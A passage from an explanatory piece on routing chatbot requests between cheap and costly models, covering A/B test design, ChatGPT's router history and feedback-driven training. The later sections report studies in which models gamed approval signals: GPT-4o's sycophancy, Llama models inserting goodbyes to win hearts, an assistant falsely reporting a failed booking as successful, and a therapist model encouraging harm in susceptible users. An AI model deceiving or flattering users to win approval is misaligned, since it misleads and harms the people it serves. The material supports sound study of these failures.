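Having two experts grade each of the two models' answers to 300 requests takes 1,200 judgements, which cost about 12,000 dollars at 10 dollars each. In the running example, perfect routing gains 22 dollars per 1,000 requests over using the small model for everything. If the ratings made that whole gain possible, it would cover their cost after about 550,000 requests. A small service might do better to use one model for every request than to pay for routing.

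## Testing the router on live traffic

Logs and ratings describe answers that people received under an old router. A new router changes those answers, and people may respond by waiting, giving up, complaining more or bringing harder tasks. To measure this, a service has to give the new router to a random group of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two groups. Software companies call this an A/B test.

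### Setting up the comparison

The service first has to choose whether to randomly assign conversations or users to each router. Assigning whole conversations keeps one router's mistakes from affecting the other's results, and it suits outcomes that appear quickly, such as whether an answer was correct. To measure return visits, the service has to assign users and keep each one in the same group for weeks. If someone uses both routers, the service can't tell which one affected whether they came back.

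Assigning users makes the results less precise, because one person's requests tend to resemble one another. The variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests from the same user. With 20 requests each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the test needs almost twice as many requests as it would if they were independent.

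Before the test starts, the service should write down which outcomes it will measure, how long the test will run and how it will decide whether to keep the router. If it checks five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, a router that changes nothing will still appear to change at least one of them 23% of the time. Stopping the test as soon as the results look good makes false positives even more common. The test should also run for several weeks, because people often behave differently when something is new.

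The table applies this to the running example. One group gets the small model for everything, and the other gets the ideal router, which sends hard requests to the large model. The table assumes that the small model takes 5 seconds and the large one takes 25, and that better answers raise weekly return visits by half a point. The last column gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the records are independent.

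| Outcome | Small model for everything | Router | Sample needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, graded by experts | 86% | 92% | 420 requests |
| Requests that draw a complaint | 9.9% | 7.8% | 2,900 requests |
| Users who return the next week | 60% | 60.5% | 150,000 users |
| Average wait | 5 seconds | 9 seconds | Logged for every request |
| Average cost | 1 cent | 1.8 cents | Logged for every request |

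Only a large service could detect such a small change in return visits. The router makes a fifth of requests 20 seconds slower and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average wait understates the delay for the slower requests. A service should report the slowest waits as well as the average.

Computing both routers' decisions for every request in both groups, and comparing only the requests on which they differ, can reduce grading considerably. In the example, the routers differ only on hard requests, where the success rates are 50% and 80%. Detecting that gap would take about 36 hard requests in each group, which a group of 180 requests contains. The method works best for the first message of a conversation, because the first answer can change what the user asks next.

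### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose that 30% of people with hard requests leave during the 25-second wait for the large model. The large model's success rate on those requests then falls from 80% to 56%. After subtracting the model's cost, each request is worth 23 cents, less than the 24 cents the small model would produce. Yet complaints about the large model fall from 12% to 8.4%, because people who leave before the answer appears don't complain about it. Anyone tracking only complaints would conclude that the large model had improved.

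A high or low number of return visits can be misleading. Users may come back twice to fix a wrong answer but have no reason to return that day after a right one. Over months, good answers probably bring people back, but few tests last that long. Counting the days on which a user completed a task would be better than counting visits, if the service can detect completed tasks.

The reward formula combines these outcomes, but the service should still check each one separately. A router that saves 2 cents in costs but loses 1 cent's worth of correct answers has a better total reward, yet the service may not want it for medical questions. The service can set limits in advance, for instance that correctness may not fall by more than a point on any important type of request, and compare total reward only among routers that meet them.

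### ChatGPT's router from August to December 2025

The largest public trial of a router took place in ChatGPT, but OpenAI has released too little about it for outsiders to treat it as a controlled test. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. The router replaced a menu that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the model many people were used to, from the menu at the same time.

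Altman wrote on 8 August that GPT-5's router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day, its first in use, and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He announced changes to the router's decision boundary and promised to show users which model was answering. He also said that OpenAI would double the limits for Plus subscribers, let them return to GPT-4o, and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models.

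OpenAI restored manual control within days. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes the new menu and reports that Altman expected most people to want Auto. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for all paying users and temporarily raised the limit on reasoning to 3,000 messages a week. Some users suspected that the router existed to send expensive requests to cheaper models.

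Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The router probably caused most of the increase among free users. Among Plus subscribers, the higher limits and the new manual modes may also have contributed.

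Four months later, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for users of the free plan and of Go, a 5-dollar plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected reasoning themselves. In its release note of 11 December, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". But free users could already select reasoning by hand, so the change removed an option without adding one. OpenAI also told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the feature back once the technology improved.

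A single unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily active users (*OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users*, 2025). WIRED did not report the size of the fall or how OpenAI had measured it. Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, gave WIRED a plausible explanation. He said that consumer chatbots in general compete with Google's fast search, and that 20 seconds of "thinking dots" is not very engaging.

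Journalists attributed the removal to cost. WIRED noted that reasoning models are more expensive to run and called the router a costly bet, while Gizmodo described the removal as a cost-saving measure and expected many free users not to notice which model they were using. This explanation is plausible because free users pay nothing for the extra computing, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason. Higher costs and lower daily use could both have contributed to the decision.

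### What the episode shows about preferences

Altman's figures are good evidence that automatic selection can change behaviour a great deal, but they don't reliably show what people wanted before or after the change. Under 1% of free users chose reasoning when they had to find it themselves, though The Decoder observes that most users don't know that models with different abilities exist. The router made the choice for most of the 7% who used reasoning afterwards.

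The reported fall in daily users, if it happened, could have come from a small minority. Suppose the router sent an extra 6% of free users to a reasoning model each day, and one in 20 of them stayed away the next day as a result. The number of daily free users would drop by 0.3%, or 300,000 for every 100 million. OpenAI would notice that drop, even though 19 in 20 of the extra users sent to the reasoning model kept coming back and may have had better answers.

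The fall is strong evidence that this router put people off if OpenAI measured it by assigning the router to random users, but weak evidence if OpenAI compared the months before and after the launch. The model's personality, the usage limits and the menu all changed in the same week as the router. Some people thought the router wasn't the main problem. William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that users were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

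Daily use depends on both people's impatience and their opinion of the answers, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show whether someone would wait a minute if they knew that waiting would make a mistake less likely. Clicks on ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which cut the model's thinking short, were a better measure of impatience because each one recorded a person's decision to stop waiting for a particular request. Comparing clicks across types of request would help to estimate the waiting charge w in the reward formula, at least for people who noticed the button.

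The episode does support giving delay substantial weight for casual users. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers in December. This may be because paying users bring harder tasks and are more willing to wait, or because OpenAI preferred to use its computing power on customers who pay for it.

### Choosing a model in ChatGPT in late 2026

OpenAI also removed the router for paying users. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro users got a simpler menu on 10 June 2026, with the options Instant, Medium and High, plus more powerful ones for Pro. They could choose whether Instant switched to Medium automatically when a question needed more reasoning. On 14 September, OpenAI retired that automatic switching for Plus and Pro users worldwide, without giving a reason in its announcement.

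By the end of October, users mainly chose how long a model should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that uses GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High and GPT-6 Astra only at Pro. Free and Go users get the smaller Luna model and can press a "Think" button for harder questions, which makes Luna reason instead of calling a larger model. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons or when a user reaches a limit, and Business customers have a setting that lets Instant think for longer when needed.

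Two other changes affect what a service could learn from this system. Since June, paying users of the mobile apps have been able to hold down the send button and choose a model for one message without changing their default. That choice is much clearer evidence of which model a user wanted for a particular request than a remembered setting is. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering before it finishes thinking. People may mind a long wait less if they have something to read, so measurements of impatience from 2025 could already be out of date.

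Automatic selection has returned in a different part of ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that dots will choose between models such as GPT-6 Astra and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra, and can switch models within a task. A user who has left a dot to plan a holiday isn't watching the screen for a reply, so the main objection to the old router is much weaker here. But the user also sees less of the work, and has fewer chances to react to a mistake before the dot builds on it.

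### When approval becomes the target

A router trained on users' reactions learns to get good reactions. OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over the training of an answering model, GPT-4o, in an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company reported that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

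OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

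The live test did not reveal that the new model was sycophantic. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response. By Sunday, two days after the rollout was complete, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

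OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, but people can also stay satisfied for a long time with a model that agrees with them.

Meta has published figures for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers in Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the hearts. They then trained three versions of one of Meta's Llama models, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users at random to one of the three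 versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The word "bye" appears in the table because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation, sometimes in every message. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

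The analysis treats every prompt as independent, although the test assigned users to groups. Even on that assumption, the 9.7% increase is barely significant, and a design effect of only 1.2 would make it insignificant. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of just over 0.02 between outcomes for the same user would produce that design effect. The 28% increase would remain significant with a design effect of more than 8.

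The reward model predicted heart reactions very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts on live traffic. This shows that the reward predicts the reaction, which a service could easily mistake for proof that the reward is sound.

Older experiments with simulated users suggest how much worse this could become. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on the reactions of users played by other language models. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had worked.

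In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise and encourage those users, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the difference. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant started to talk users out of booking.

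The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often real people would. The models were also small and are now old. The results are still relevant because a model found the weakness in its feedback even when only a small minority of users had that weakness.

### What carries over to a router

A router doesn't write answers, so it can't invent a booking or start saying goodbye. It can please people only by choosing whichever of two existing answers they will like better. Training it therefore can't produce the gradually stranger behaviour that training an answering model can, and a service can inspect both models before putting them behind the router.

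But the same weakness can still lead the router to choose a model whose mistakes are harder for users to notice. In the running example, the router goes wrong when users complain more readily about the large model, and an agreeable small model has the same effect. If users complain about only 20% of the small model's failures instead of 40%, its complaint rate on hard requests falls to 12.5%, almost the same as the large model's 12%, and the router sends every hard request to the small model.

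Targeting also carries over, and it can happen without flattery. Suppose half of the hard requests come from people who can check the answers, and they complain about 70% of failures. The other half come from people who can't check the answers, and they complain about only 10% of failures. Both groups still complain about 5% of successes.

| Hard requests from | Apparent advantage of the large model | Router's choice | Success rate | Complaint rate |
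|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can check | 9.75 cents | Large model | 80% | 18% |
| People who can't check | 0.75 cents | Small model | 50% | 7.5% |

A router that can tell the groups apart gives worse service to the people least able to notice. They also complain less, so the operator would probably think they were its happiest customers. The routing error costs 11 dollars per 1,000 requests, half of what perfect routing gains. It can happen without any information about the people themselves, because the subject and wording of a request may be enough to predict whether a complaint will follow.

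Removing user features from the router's input would therefore help only partly. Correcting each group's complaint rate using expert grades is better. As a further safeguard, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding answering models for hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. The equivalent for a router would be to require a minimum rate of correct answers and use satisfaction only to choose among the options that meet it.

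Over time, the router could also help select for sycophancy in the answering models, even though it writes no answers itself. If a company uses the router's records to decide which models to keep or imitate, the most agreeable ones will do well.

### The provider's interest in cheap routing

A provider that charges a flat subscription pays the full cost of each answer but receives only part of its value. In the running example, the large model adds 15 cents of value on a hard request and costs 4 cents more. A provider that counts less than about 27% of the user's benefit would send even these requests to the small model. If it also measures failure by raw complaints, the large model appears to add only 5.25 cents, and the provider would have to count at least 76% of that to use the large model.

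This can happen without anyone intending it. The 4 cents appear in the accounts the same day, while the lost successes are spread over many people and not all of them are visible. An engineer who proposes a cheaper router can show exactly how much it saves, but a colleague who objects has to find the harm in noisy data.

The usual way of reading an A/B test adds to the imbalance. Suppose a service stops using the ideal router and sends every request to the small model, and its success rate falls from 92% to 86%. In nearly four out of five tests with 500 requests per group, the rise in complaints would not reach statistical significance. The service would then report that it had cut costs with no significant effect on satisfaction.

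The remedy is to adopt the cheaper router only if a test shows that it does little harm, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Here the change saves 0.8 cents per request. With a success worth 50 cents, that saving offsets a fall of at most 1.6 percentage points in the success rate. To have a good chance of showing that a harmless router stays within this margin, the service needs about 4,500 graded answers in each group, or about 36,000 requests if it relies on complaints. If it can't collect either sample, it won't know whether the saving is worthwhile.

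Users have even less information, so their suspicions in August 2025 are understandable. Showing which model answered helps somewhat, but publishing the rate of correct answers alongside the share of requests each model handles would help more.

### Checks to keep running

A successful test reflects the models, users and prices of the weeks when it ran. Once the router is in use, the most important check is whether the small model's answers are correct. In the example, the ideal router sends only easy requests to the small model, which succeeds on 95% of them. If half of the hard requests started going to the small model too, its success rate would fall to 90%. Experts grading 300 of its answers a week would probably notice the drop within a week or two. Running the large model on the same requests shows how many of the small model's failures it would have avoided, and therefore whether the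 router is at fault.

The service should also break its results down by plan, language, type of task and experience with AI. If the success rate for 2% of users falls from 92% to 50%, the overall rate drops by only 0.84 points, and detecting that would take more than 8,000 graded answers. About 20 answers from the affected group would be plenty, but it is hard to know which group to examine. The service could start with people who rarely complain and whose requests nearly always go to the small model, because a complaint-trained router's mistakes would go unnoticed there.

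Finally, part of the traffic should be routed at random for as long as the router is in use. These requests allow fair comparisons of the two models, but they can't show how months of cheaper answers affect users' trust. To measure that, the service needs a small group of users whose requests are always handled in a fixed way, such as by the large model, with new users replacing them from time to time. Detecting a half-point change in return visits takes about 150,000 people in each group, so a smaller service could detect only larger effects. It could still keep the random requests, which cost very little.
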